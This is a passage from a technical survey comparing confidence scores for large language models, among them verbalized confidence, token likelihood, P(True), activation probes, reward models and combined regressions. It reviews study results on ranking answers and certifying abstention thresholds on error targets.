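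A model asked to state its confidence as a number tends to reuse a few values. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of their questions, so those answers can't be ranked against each other. In a biography printed by Goren and colleagues, keeping material with a confidence above 95 retained 74% of the information, and 46% of the claims in it were wrong. Raising the threshold to 99 retained 27.5% of the information, with 18% of the claims wrong. Almost half of the information fell between these two thresholds, and the error rate above 95 was far higher than the 5% that a stated confidence of 95 would suggest.

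In 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues found that token probabilities clearly beat verbalized confidence on twelve question sets, with up to 250 questions from each. For Llama 2, the AUROC averaged 0.738 with the probability of the chosen answer and 0.548 with the confidence figure the model wrote. For text-davinci-003, the averages were 0.717 and 0.504. Stronger models wrote better confidence figures, but GPT-4 still reached only 0.650. The choice among 24 prompts, including ones that asked for reasoning first or for words such as "very sure", made very little difference.

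Goren and colleagues found the opposite order three years later with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They asked it for biographies, split each into about 70 single claims, and ranked the claims by three scores. A separate program then checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Score for each claim | AUROC | Area under risk-coverage curve, ×100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.74 | 44.30 |
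| Averaged log-likelihood | 0.69 | 52.29 |
| P(True) | 0.35 | 69.42 |

Averaged log-likelihood was the best of many likelihood scores they tried, including the lowest token probability and the spread of the probabilities.

Several features of this experiment favour verbalized confidence and make the result hard to generalise. Goren and colleagues could not use the likelihoods of the original text and had to compute new ones by feeding the rewritten claims back into the model, which they describe as a close proxy. The model gave its verbalized score after reasoning in writing and seeing all the claims together. The comparison covers one model and one set of prompts. The program that labelled the claims also ran on gpt-oss-120b, so its mistakes may coincide with those of the model it was checking, although it agreed well with hand labels on a sample of 500.

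Coverage also means something different in this experiment. It is the share of information left after the system replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as a decade in place of a date. An operator who answers or declines whole questions can use the ranking results but not the coverage figures. The paper also proposes a threshold rule with a high-probability guarantee, but the comparison of the three scores doesn't use it.

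Verbalized confidence also worked on short factual questions. Zong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. When it answered 97% of the questions, 53.3% of its answers were wrong. Releasing only the 56.4% with the highest verbalized confidence cut the error rate to 32.3%. Adding the payoffs and a short list of honesty principles to the prompt gave 35.5% at the same coverage, slightly worse for this model than ranking by confidence alone. Averaged over three models, the full prompt was better at withholding wrong answers while keeping correct ones.

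The system declined almost half the questions and still had an error rate of 32%, mostly because the model gets fewer than half of its answers right. With that accuracy, even a perfect confidence score could cover only about half of the questions at a 10% error target.

Telling the model in the prompt that it may say "I don't know" gives the operator much less control, because there is no score to threshold. The operator can only certify the behaviour the prompt produces or decline to certify it. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

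### Scores that rank answers backwards

Some of these scores rank wrong answers highest. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 models on 524 questions about learning, attention, social reasoning and similar skills. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The two choices give a four-level score, with "keep and bet" the highest. This is a coarser form of verbalized confidence than a percentage.

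DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 85.3% of the questions right. Among the 30% of answers it ranked highest, 55.1% were right, and among the top 10%, only 11.3% were. Its AUROC was 0.031. It kept 18.1% of its answers, a quarter of which were correct, and withdrew the rest, of which 98.6% were correct.

A score this consistently wrong is still informative. If the system reversed it and released only the answers the model withdrew, it would cover 81.9% of the questions with 1.4% errors. The model may have read the instruction the other way round, but we can't tell from Cacioli's data. An operator would have to certify the reversed score on fresh labels before using it, and the reversal might not hold on other questions. On questions about the model's own knowledge, DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.504, which is close to chance, so neither the score nor its reverse was useful there.

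Other models' scores barely varied. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and its kept and withdrawn answers were equally accurate, at about 94%. Alibaba's Qwen 80B Think withdrew five of its 524 answers. Raising the threshold barely improved accuracy for either model.

Fourteen of the 20 models gave scores that Cacioli classed as valid, with an average AUROC of 0.624. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 92.7% right over all questions and 98.7% right on the 30% it ranked highest. Its AUROC was 0.965 on questions about planning and control but 0.485, about chance, on questions about predicting its own future performance. A good result on a mixed set of questions can therefore obscure a type of question on which the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

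The other scores also sometimes rank answers backwards, as PaLM-2's summed likelihood and gpt-oss-120b's P(True) did. TinyLlama's P(True) scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.562 for averaged likelihood. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 programming tasks, CodeLlama passed 6.5% and Qwen2.5-Coder passed 8.2%. None of the 114 programs each model was most confident in passed, whereas a random 114 would have included about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder.

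A certified system that used DeepSeek-R1's score with a 10% error target would not answer any questions. An operator who assumed that high confidence meant a correct answer and set a threshold by hand would release mostly wrong answers.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which complicates every score in this section. For likelihood, the operator has to decide whether to count the reasoning tokens. If they are included, the score mostly reflects the reasoning's wording and length. With only the answer tokens, the score may be high even when the reasoning is wrong, because the model can be nearly certain of the answer given the reasoning it has already written.

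In Phalod's experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did badly with every confidence score. It also got only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The procedure scored each option directly without letting the model reason first, so the result is weak evidence of how such a model would rank answers in normal use.

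Results are mixed for models that can reason at length. Verbalized confidence ranked gpt-oss-120b's claims fairly well. In Cacioli's test, all three models whose scores failed can reason at length, but so can several whose scores worked. The test's only close comparison is between two versions of the same Qwen model. The "Instruct" version had an AUROC of 0.584 and the "Think" version 0.518, so confidence was slightly worse in the version trained to reason.

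Training a reasoning model to state its confidence doesn't cure the bunching. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares two methods of this kind, called RLCR and DCPO, with a trained readout called CREDO that produces a finely graded number in place of written text. On mathematics problems, the written figures left 15 usable thresholds with RLCR and 22 with DCPO, and the readout left 372. The accuracy among answered questions, again without a certificate, was:

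| Score | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readout (CREDO) | 98.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Written figure (DCPO) | 95.8% | 94.1% | 90.9% |
| Written figure (RLCR) | 95.2% | 91.0% | 87.8% |

The readout could answer 80% of the questions within a 5% error target. Of the three coverage levels, both written confidence scores met that target only at 50%. The readout also had fewer errors on code at most coverage levels, although RLCR had fewer at very low coverage. The DCPO model gave its highest score to half of the code problems, so no threshold on that score could answer fewer than half. The three methods differ in training as well as in the number of distinct scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from ties alone.

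How a model expresses confidence before this kind of training also affects the result. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning models before the confidence training raised certified coverage for every method tested.

### Which scores an interface allows

An operator who runs an open-weight model can compute any of these scores. Through a commercial interface, the choice depends on what the provider returns:

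| Score | What the operator needs | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summed or averaged likelihood | The probability of each token the model wrote | None |
| Maximum option probability | The probability of every option, including those the model didn't choose | One scoring pass per option |
| P(True) | The probabilities of "True" and "False" at one position | One short call |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | None, or one short call |
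| Surrogate likelihood | A second model that exposes its probabilities | One call to that model |

Access to token probabilities has varied over time. In 2023, Ren and colleagues could get only the five most likely tokens at each position from the GPT-3 interface. This was enough to identify the model's preferred answer but not the probability of a particular letter such as "E", so they could not test some of their scores. The interfaces for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned no output probabilities at the time, and Shrivastava and colleagues reported the same limit for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 as of November 2023.

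The limit still applied to some models in 2026. Zong and colleagues list ranking by token probability as unsupported for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and could run it only on the open Llama-3-8B. Their report covers only what those two interfaces allowed during one experiment. Providers set access separately for each model and change it, so operators should check the current reference page for their exact model and version before building on a likelihood score. When an interface doesn't return probabilities, verbalized confidence is the only score in this section that the answering model can supply by itself in one reply.

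Shrivastava and colleagues proposed using a surrogate model to get around the restriction. The system takes its answer from the closed model, gives the same question to an open model, and uses the open model's probability for its own answer as the confidence score. They measured average accuracy on answered questions across all coverage levels. Replacing verbalized confidence with the Llama 2 surrogate's score raised this average from 80.5% to 82.1% for GPT-4, from 73.5% to 76.3% for Claude 1.3, and from 59.0% to 72.1% for GPT-3.5.

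This works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. It worked even with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which got 47.2% of the questions right compared with GPT-4's 73.5%. But the surrogate never sees the answer it is scoring, so its confidence stays high when the closed model gets an easy question wrong.

Shrivastava and colleagues also mixed the two scores, and the mixture reached 83.4% for GPT-4. Even a weight of 0.001 on the surrogate worked well. A weight that small can hardly reorder answers with different stated confidences, so it mainly ranks the many answers with a stated confidence of 0.9.

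## Trained probes, verifiers and combined scores

An operator with a set of answers marked right or wrong can train a classifier to predict which new answers are right, and use its output as the confidence score. A probe is a small classifier that takes the answering model's internal activations as input. A verifier is a separate model that takes the text of the question and the finished answer. A classifier can also combine other confidence scores, such as token likelihood and the agreement between repeated samples, into one.

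### How a correctness probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token, known as an activation or hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the vector has 3,584 entries. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, follow the usual recipe for turning these vectors into a score:

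1. Let the model answer N training questions.
2. Save the activation hᵢ for each answer, always at the same layer and the same token position.
3. Set yᵢ = +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Azizian and colleagues had another language model compare each answer with a reference.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which means finding the weights θ and the offset b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

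The first part is small when θ·h + b is large for right answers and very negative for wrong ones. The second part penalises large weights. The score for a new answer is θ·h + b. The model has already produced h while writing the answer, so computing the score takes a few thousand multiplications and no extra run of the model.

The penalty matters because a probe usually has more weights than training examples. With a few hundred labels and thousands of weights, some setting of θ will perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones in the training data, even if the labels are random. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that, at the default penalty, the probes' AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on test data. Compressing the activations to 512 dimensions cut the gap to about 0.01, and tuning the penalty instead closed most of the original gap.

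The operator also has to choose which layer and token the probe reads. Azizian and colleagues tried the last layer and a layer three quarters of the way up, at the token that ends the answer and the one before it, and got similar results from all four combinations. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) instead read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A system with such a probe can abstain without generating an answer. But the probe's score depends only on the question and the model, so different answers to the same question get the same score.

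### Entropy probes, reward models and judges

A probe can instead be trained to predict semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of samples in group j. Phillips and colleagues computed this entropy from ten samples per question and trained a second logistic regression on the activations to predict whether it was above or below the median.

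This semantic entropy probe needs no correctness labels, and it needs the samples only during training. But without those labels, the training target marks a question as low in uncertainty even if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Averaged over four models, the entropy probe had an AUROC of 0.745 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.826 for semantic entropy itself and 0.801 for the correctness probe.

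Verifiers read text, so they also work when the answering model is closed. A reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers often train one on pairs of answers to the same question, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer a′, by minimising −log σ(r(q, a) − r(q, a′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one question leaves it unchanged.

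Abstention requires ranking answers to different questions, but a pairwise loss only trains a reward model to rank answers to the same question. Suppose a reward model gives question A's right and wrong answers 7 and 6, and question B's right and wrong answers 3 and 1. Its pairwise loss is low. But if the system drafts the wrong answer to A and the right answer to B, a threshold of 5 releases the wrong answer and withholds the right one. Training the reward model on right-or-wrong labels, with the same loss as a probe, would penalize the high score for A's wrong answer, because that loss depends on each answer's own score.

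A prompted judge is a general language model used, without further training, to assess whether an answer to a question is correct. Its score can be the probability of "Yes", computed like P(True) but by a different model, or a written grade, which produces ties as verbalized confidence does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) compared judges with likelihood and sampling scores on question-answering benchmarks, and the judges generally did worse. The best of the other scores varied by dataset and model.

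*Grounding Probes* falls between the two families. A separate "observer" model reads the finished answer, and a probe classifies the observer's activations. The operator gets a trained score without access to the answering model's internals, but the method requires one pass through the observer.

| Trained or borrowed score | What it reads | What training needs | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
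| Correctness probe | The answering model's activations | Right-or-wrong labels | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy probe | The answering model's activations | Repeated samples, no labels | Almost none |
| Probe on an observer | Another model's activations | Right-or-wrong labels | One pass through the observer |
| Reward model | Question and answer | Preference pairs or right-or-wrong labels | One pass through the reward model |
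| Prompted judge | Question and answer | Nothing | One call to the judge |

### Probe against semantic entropy on four models

Phillips and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten as open-ended ones). For each model and question set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. The last column below shows results for a logistic regression on semantic entropy and the correctness probe's output.

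| Questions | Model | Right answers | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Correctness probe (AUROC) | Both (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.3% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
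| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40.4% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36.4% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50.3% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

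On TriviaQA, semantic entropy does better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, worse for Qwen, and equally well for Gemma. Each test set has only 150 questions, so the figures have standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.06, and many of the smaller gaps could be noise.

Qwen's result on TriviaQA comes from wrong answers with zero semantic entropy. For a large share of its answers, both right and wrong, all ten samples meant the same thing, so the semantic entropy was zero. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

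A probe can recover coverage by splitting this tied block. Suppose 40% of the questions have zero semantic entropy, 8% of the answers to those questions are wrong, and the error rate is higher on the rest. At a 5% target, a system that uses semantic entropy alone can't answer any questions. If a probe splits the block into one half with 3% errors and another with 13%, the system can answer at least the first half, which is 20% of all questions.

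For Ministral on BioASQ, errors among the most confident answers made low error targets hard to meet. None of the entropy-based scores got the error rate below 15% at a useful coverage, although a perfect score could have answered up to 59% of the questions at that rate. When Phillips and colleagues tuned a threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. Adding the probe lowered the error rate among the most confident answers, and the results came closer to the targets.

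Semantic entropy alone had a higher AUROC than the combination (0.811 compared with 0.791), but the combination had a better risk-coverage curve. The area under its curve exceeded that of a perfect ranking by 0.114, compared with 0.132 for semantic entropy alone.

### How much the combination adds

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining an entropy score with the correctness probe generally helps, except for semantic entropy on MedicalQA. Their full results support this for the entropy scores that take little compute. Adding the probe raised AUROC in 10 of 12 cases for averaged likelihood and in 9 of 12 for the entropy probe, and both combinations still need only one pass through the model.

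Semantic entropy gains less from being combined with the probe. The combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in 5 of the 12 cases, and a better risk-coverage area in 7. Averaged over the models, adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA. Adding semantic entropy to the probe, however, raised AUROC in all 12 cases. For an operator who can draw ten samples per question, the probe is therefore optional, and worth adding only if it helps on the model in use.

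For Ministral on MedicalQA, adding a second input lowered AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628, although an extra input should rarely make a fitted score much worse. The drop may have occurred because Phillips and colleagues trained the two-input regression on the same 700 questions as the probe. The probe's predictions look better on those questions than they will on new ones, so the regression can give them too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call it mild. The probe's test AUROC was only 0.569, so the regression would have given it little weight if fitted to its predictions on questions outside its training set.

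The standard remedy is to split the training questions into five parts, train the probe on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a probe that was not trained on that question. The combiner is then trained on those scores.

The thresholds in this study are also not certified. Phillips and colleagues picked the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the 150 calibration questions met the target, and they make no claim of conformal validity. At α = δ = 5%, the exact test needs at least 59 correct answers with no errors, and some calibration sets had too few correct answers to meet that requirement. Gemma got about 55 of its BioASQ calibration questions right, and no model got more than 35 right on MedicalQA, so no threshold could have been certified in these cases, even with a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

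The low accuracy on MedicalQA makes its results hard to interpret in other ways too. For Gemma, six of the seven scores had the same gap of 0.657 between target and realised error, which is consistent with answering no questions at any target from 5% to 30%. The study also covers only short factual answers from small models, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently.

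### Probes that read layers and attention

Most probes use the activation at a single layer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses the path by which the model reached that activation. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a vector to the running state. The paper describes the sequence of these vectors with ten measurements per layer, such as the angle between successive vectors and the length of their sum divided by the sum of their lengths. This ratio is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they cancel out. A logistic regression takes as inputs these measurements and their products with the maximum option probability.

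They tested nine models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five multiple-choice sets of 10,000 questions each. The probe had a better risk-coverage area (the error rate averaged over all coverage levels) than the maximum option probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. The gains were largest where the option probability did worst. For Qwen2.5-72B choosing between summaries of a document, this average fell from 25.6% to 8.8%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it fell only from 7.3% to 5.3%.

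The shape of the curves matters more for low error targets. With Qwen2.5-72B, the option probability had a spike of errors among its most confident answers on every question set. The probe's error rate rose smoothly from zero and stayed low until about 50–60% coverage.

The ten measurements discard some information. A larger classifier that read the full activations of every layer did better by more than two points in 15 of the 45 pairings. For Llama-3.1-8B on the summaries, its average error rate was 13.0%, compared with 21.1% for the trajectory probe and 42.2% for the option probability. Both classifiers had 8,000 labelled questions per model and question set, more than ten times as many as Phillips and colleagues used to train their probes.

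Attention maps are another source of confidence scores. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes, for every token, how much weight to put on each earlier token. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on these weights that can score a model it wasn't trained on. This is difficult because heads with similar functions sit at different positions in different models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, on a measurement associated with hallucination, and found a correlation of 0.04 between matching positions.

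The classifier gives the same output whatever the order of the heads within each layer. It is trained on labelled answers from several models, then applied to a new one without further labels. Across 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest alternative by 14 AUROC points in the best case and added less than 8% overhead to generating the answer. It produces a score after every token, so a system can stop generating a bad answer partway through. An operator still needs labelled answers from the new model to certify a threshold, but not to train the classifier.

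### Whether a probe carries over

Labels are expensive, so an operator may want to train a probe on public trivia questions and use it on a subject such as contract law. Most evidence indicates that this works only between similar subjects. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven question sets and tested each on the others. Probes trained on one set of general factual questions worked on the other factual sets, but probes for biology questions and mathematics problems didn't transfer. Training on every set except the target gave much worse results than training on the target.

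Several other studies also found that probes don't transfer reliably to new data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple and elaborate probes performed close to chance outside their training distribution, and that the elaborate ones had no clear advantage within it. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on individual neurons in six subject areas and five models, and found that the useful neurons differed between areas. Eusebi and colleagues' trajectory probes beat the option probability in only some cases on a question set left out of training.

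*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a probe trained on TriviaQA transferred well to BioASQ in Gemma 3 4B, with an AUROC of 0.868, although this kind of transfer failed for Azizian and colleagues. The BioASQ probe transferred poorly in the other direction, with an AUROC of 0.969 on its own questions but only 0.626 and 0.646 on the two general sets.

Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the cosine between probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs, and argue that probes fail to transfer because their weight vectors point in different directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found no cosine above 0.31 between directions for science reasoning, school biology and common misconceptions in five models. But two random directions in a space with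 3,584 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.5 reflects a good deal of shared structure.

Different weights can also produce similar scores, because the entries of an activation are correlated. That would explain why the Gemma probes transferred even though probes trained on different question sets relied on largely different neurons. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the cosine accounts for about a third of the variation in how much AUROC a probe loses on a new set. Measuring AUROC on a sample of the new questions is a better way to estimate that loss than comparing weights.

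The type of task can matter as much as the subject. *Grounding Probes* trained its probes on answers that a model wrote from supplied documents, then tested them on a different benchmark. Their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue, and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The training data included summaries, so the drop on summaries isn't just due to an unfamiliar format.

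Changing the prompt does less damage. *HACK* (2025) found that probes trained under one way of eliciting errors came within 5% of probes trained under the target setting. Changing the model whose answers the probe learns from gives mixed results. *HACK* also found that probes trained on a model's own errors were better than those trained on generic data. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on the activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model as it processed either its own text or text from Llama-3.1-8B. The probe trained on Llama's text did almost as well, with a difference in AUC of at most 0.02. A probe's weights can't be reused on another model, because the entries of that model's activations mean different things.

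An operator who calibrates on the questions users will ask will discover during calibration if a probe transfers badly, because few or no thresholds will pass the test. A probe trained on one subject becomes dangerous when the calibration questions also cover only that subject and users then ask about others. The probe may rank those other questions almost at random, and no certificate covers them.

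### Fitting a combined score

A combined score is a logistic regression whose inputs are other scores:

s = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Fitting works as it does for a probe, but with K scores instead of thousands of activation entries, so it needs far fewer labels. The weights also adjust for differences in scale, such as between a log-probability of −40 and an agreement rate of 0.7. As with a probe, the labels used to fit the weights can't also be used to certify the threshold.

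*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) is the broadest test of this approach. It covers two GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models on nine datasets of short answers, long answers and code. The combiner's inputs were likelihoods, several measures of agreement over ten samples, P(True) and verbalized confidence. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings.

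Combining scores often brought only small gains, with AUROC rising by 0.01 to 0.02 on code. Chauhan and colleagues point out that they picked the best single score using the test data, which overstates the performance an operator could expect from it. But they also report the best of four ways of combining scores, which gives the combinations a similar advantage. Logistic regression was the steadiest of the four, and its performance levelled off after 200 to 300 labels in most short-answer settings.

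Combined scores transferred to new datasets better than activation probes usually do. Chauhan and colleagues trained a combination on one dataset and tested it on another in the same field, such as a second set of mathematics problems, and it still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings. This is probably because agreement between samples means much the same thing on any set of questions, while an entry in an activation vector may not. The study didn't test transfer between fields, where probes did worst.

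Combining only the sampling-based scores, which need no access to probabilities, was nearly as good as combining all the scores. Combining only the likelihood scores from a single answer helped little, because they are all computed from the same token probabilities.

A score that works well on its own doesn't always improve a combination. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score that, used alone, gave the fewest errors when the system answered 50% to 60% of the questions. Adding it to a regression that already used the top probability and the entropy made no overall difference.

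### UniCR and a seven-signal regression

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives some coverage figures at a 5% error rate for a combined score called UniCR. The score uses 8 to 32 numbers per answer: likelihood and token entropy, agreement over three samples, how well retrieved documents support or contradict the answer, and whether it passes checks by tools such as unit tests. A logistic regression or a small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

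Removing the agreement signals cut coverage at 5% error by 2 to 4 points, and removing code execution results cut it by 3 to 5 points on programming tasks. Three samples gave 80% to 90% of the benefit of five. Setting the threshold with a conformal rule instead of tuning it on validation data raised coverage by 2 to 6 points on long answers, and the error rate on test questions averaged 4.8% to 5.3% across tasks.

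These figures deserve little weight. Oehri and colleagues don't name the language models they used, they report changes in coverage but not the coverage itself, and the contact addresses on the paper are placeholders. The conformal rule is also wrong as printed. It sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of confidence among the wrong answers, so about 95% of the wrong answers score above it.

If the rule were reversed so that only 5% of wrong answers passed the threshold, it would limit the false-positive rate instead of the selective risk. A model that is right 70% of the time would still have a selective risk above 5% unless at least 41% of its right answers also passed. The claimed guarantee doesn't hold, but the loss from removing the agreement signals is plausible, because Chauhan and colleagues found that sampling-based scores alone were nearly as good as all the scores together.

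A smaller experiment gives its counts in full. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 100 grade-school mathematics problems four times each and took the most common answer, which was right on 62. A logistic regression then scored those answers from seven signals that need no reference answer:

- the share of samples that gave the most common answer
- the entropy of the four answers
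- the number of different answers
- whether the most common answer matched the model's single most likely attempt
- whether it matched the choice of a verifier
- the average length of the samples
- the spread of their lengths

Each problem's score came from a regression fitted on the four fifths of the problems that did not include it. The AUROC was 0.833. Of the 50 answers with the highest scores, 47 were right. Six of the next 25 were right, as were 9 of the last 25, so the score separated a mostly right half from a mostly wrong half but did not order the answers within the lower half.

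Three errors in 50 is a 6% error rate, but the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at δ = 5% is about 14.8%, so even a threshold fixed in advance could certify only a target of about 15%, not 5%. Kaliaperumal designed the regression after seeing which answers were right and describes the result as exploratory until someone repeats it on new problems.

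## Scores compared under the same certificate

Most studies rank confidence scores by AUROC or by a risk-coverage curve, but neither determines how many questions a certified system can answer. A few recent studies put several scores through the same calibration test and compare coverage, the share of questions answered. Coverage varies enormously between scores on mathematics problems with a strict error target, but it varies less between scores than between models on database queries with a loose target.

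### What has to stay the same

Two scores can reach different coverage for reasons unrelated to how well they rank answers. A fair comparison therefore fixes everything else:

- the drafted answers, because a more accurate model has a higher ceiling on coverage
- the correctness labels
- the error target, the failure probability, the kind of risk and the statistical bound
- the split into calibration and test questions, because at a low target one extra calibration error can sink a threshold
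- the number of rules each score gets to try, and the correction for trying them
- the treatment of failed calibrations, which should count as zero coverage

A score that rarely certifies can look good if the average leaves out the splits where it fails. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished answer, certified on 3 of 15 splits and answered about half the questions in those splits. Counting the other 12 splits as zero lowers the average share of questions answered to 10.2%.

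The number of rules matters because an operator who tests many thresholds and keeps the best has many chances of a lucky pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the failure probability by the number of rules, so each of m rules must have p ≤ δ/m. With a 1.5% target and δ = 5%, a single rule needs at least 199 accepted answers to pass, even if none are wrong. The minimum rises to 317 with six rules and 406 with 23. With 23 rules and one wrong answer, it is 555.

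Testing too few thresholds can also lower coverage, because a coarse grid can skip the best threshold. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of 24 rules for a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. Four methods of combining the step scores, with six thresholds each, gave 55.9% coverage, while one method with 24 closely spaced thresholds gave 66.6%. Both sets used the same reward model, answers and correction.

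### Fresh solutions against judges and reward models

Lee and colleagues' study comes close to this protocol. All its scores rank the same 2,326 mathematics answers, of which 99 (4.26%) are wrong. Five fine-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers. The failure probability is 5% and the main target is a selective risk of 1.5%. Five of the 15 splits use four models' answers for calibration and the fifth's for testing. The other ten randomly assign half of the problems to calibration and the rest to testing.

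The paper's own method, PriceCheck, uses checks that either agree or disagree with a proposed answer. In the main check, a re-solve, an 8-billion-parameter model solves the problem from scratch, and the check agrees if the model reaches the same answer. In another check, the backward probe, one model is given the proposed answer and writes reasoning that leads to it from the question. A second model then finishes the problem from that reasoning, and the check agrees if that model reaches the proposed answer.

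A schedule fixes which checks to run and when to stop. One schedule releases an answer if three re-solves in a row agree with it. Another, called a race, keeps drawing re-solves until either two agree with the answer or three disagree. It releases the answer in the first case and abstains in the second. PriceCheck tests 23 schedules fixed in advance, each at δ/23. Among those that pass, it picks the one that answers the most calibration questions.

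The scores compared with PriceCheck include a prompted judge, two process reward models, one outcome reward model, and two scores from the generator's own confidence, P(True) and mean log-probability. The judge is the standard instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, which reads the written solution, reasons for up to 1,024 tokens, and then gives a probability of "Yes, this is correct". The table gives average coverage over all 15 splits. The last column shows how many wrong answers each score would release across the splits if it released exactly 10,504 answers, as PriceCheck did at 1.5%.

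| Score | Coverage at 0.5% | At 1% | At 1.5% | At 2% | Wrong answers at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled re-solves (PriceCheck) | 23.2% | 72.1% | 76.1% | 78.9% | 44 |
| Prompted judge, 24 thresholds | 0% | 61.1% | 71.9% | 80.8% | 60 |
| Prompted judge, 6 thresholds | 0% | 52.4% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 60 |
| Process reward model, 24 thresholds | 0% | 32.1% | 66.6% | 74.2% | 97 |
| Process reward model, 4 × 6 rules | 0% | 16.7% | 55.9% | 68.1% | 97 |
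| Math-Shepherd, a second process reward model, 24 thresholds | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 23.8% | 164 |
| Outcome reward model, 6 thresholds | 0% | 0% | 10.2% | 38.6% | 195 |
| Mean log-probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 295 |
| P(True) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 372 |

About 447 of 10,504 answers released at random would be wrong, so P(True) did only slightly better than chance. PriceCheck's error rate at that coverage was about 0.4%, well under its 1.5% target, because the test requires a wide margin when there are so few errors to count.

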